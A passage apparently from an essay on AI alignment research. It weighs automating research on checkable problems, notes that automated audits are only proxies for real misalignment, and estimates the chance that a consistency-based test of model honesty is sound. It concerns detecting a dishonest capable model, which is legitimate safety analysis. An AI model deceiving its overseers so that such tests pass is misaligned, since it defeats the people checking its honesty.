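One response is to automate research only on problems whose results a program or an experiment can check. Wen and colleagues think this is already practical and would free people to work on vaguer questions. The approach suits current systems, but checkable problems are hard to separate from those that need judgment. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even automated testing of a model involves judgments about which behaviors to look for and how to interpret them. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that its automated audits are only proxies for real-world misalignment. Confining automation to checkable problems could also leave the honesty argument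 to the few people who are already short of time, and human judgment on such questions is unreliable too.

The disagreement is easier to settle for a particular decision. A 17% chance of being sound easily justifies a \$2,000 test, and requiring a higher chance would mean rejecting good proposals. But 17% is far too low to justify relying on a method whose failure nobody would notice. If the consistency proposal passed all three tests, its chance of being sound would be 40%, which would be a strong reason to keep working on it and perhaps to use it alongside other safeguards. But developers who concluded from those results that a far more capable model was honest would more likely than not be wrong.
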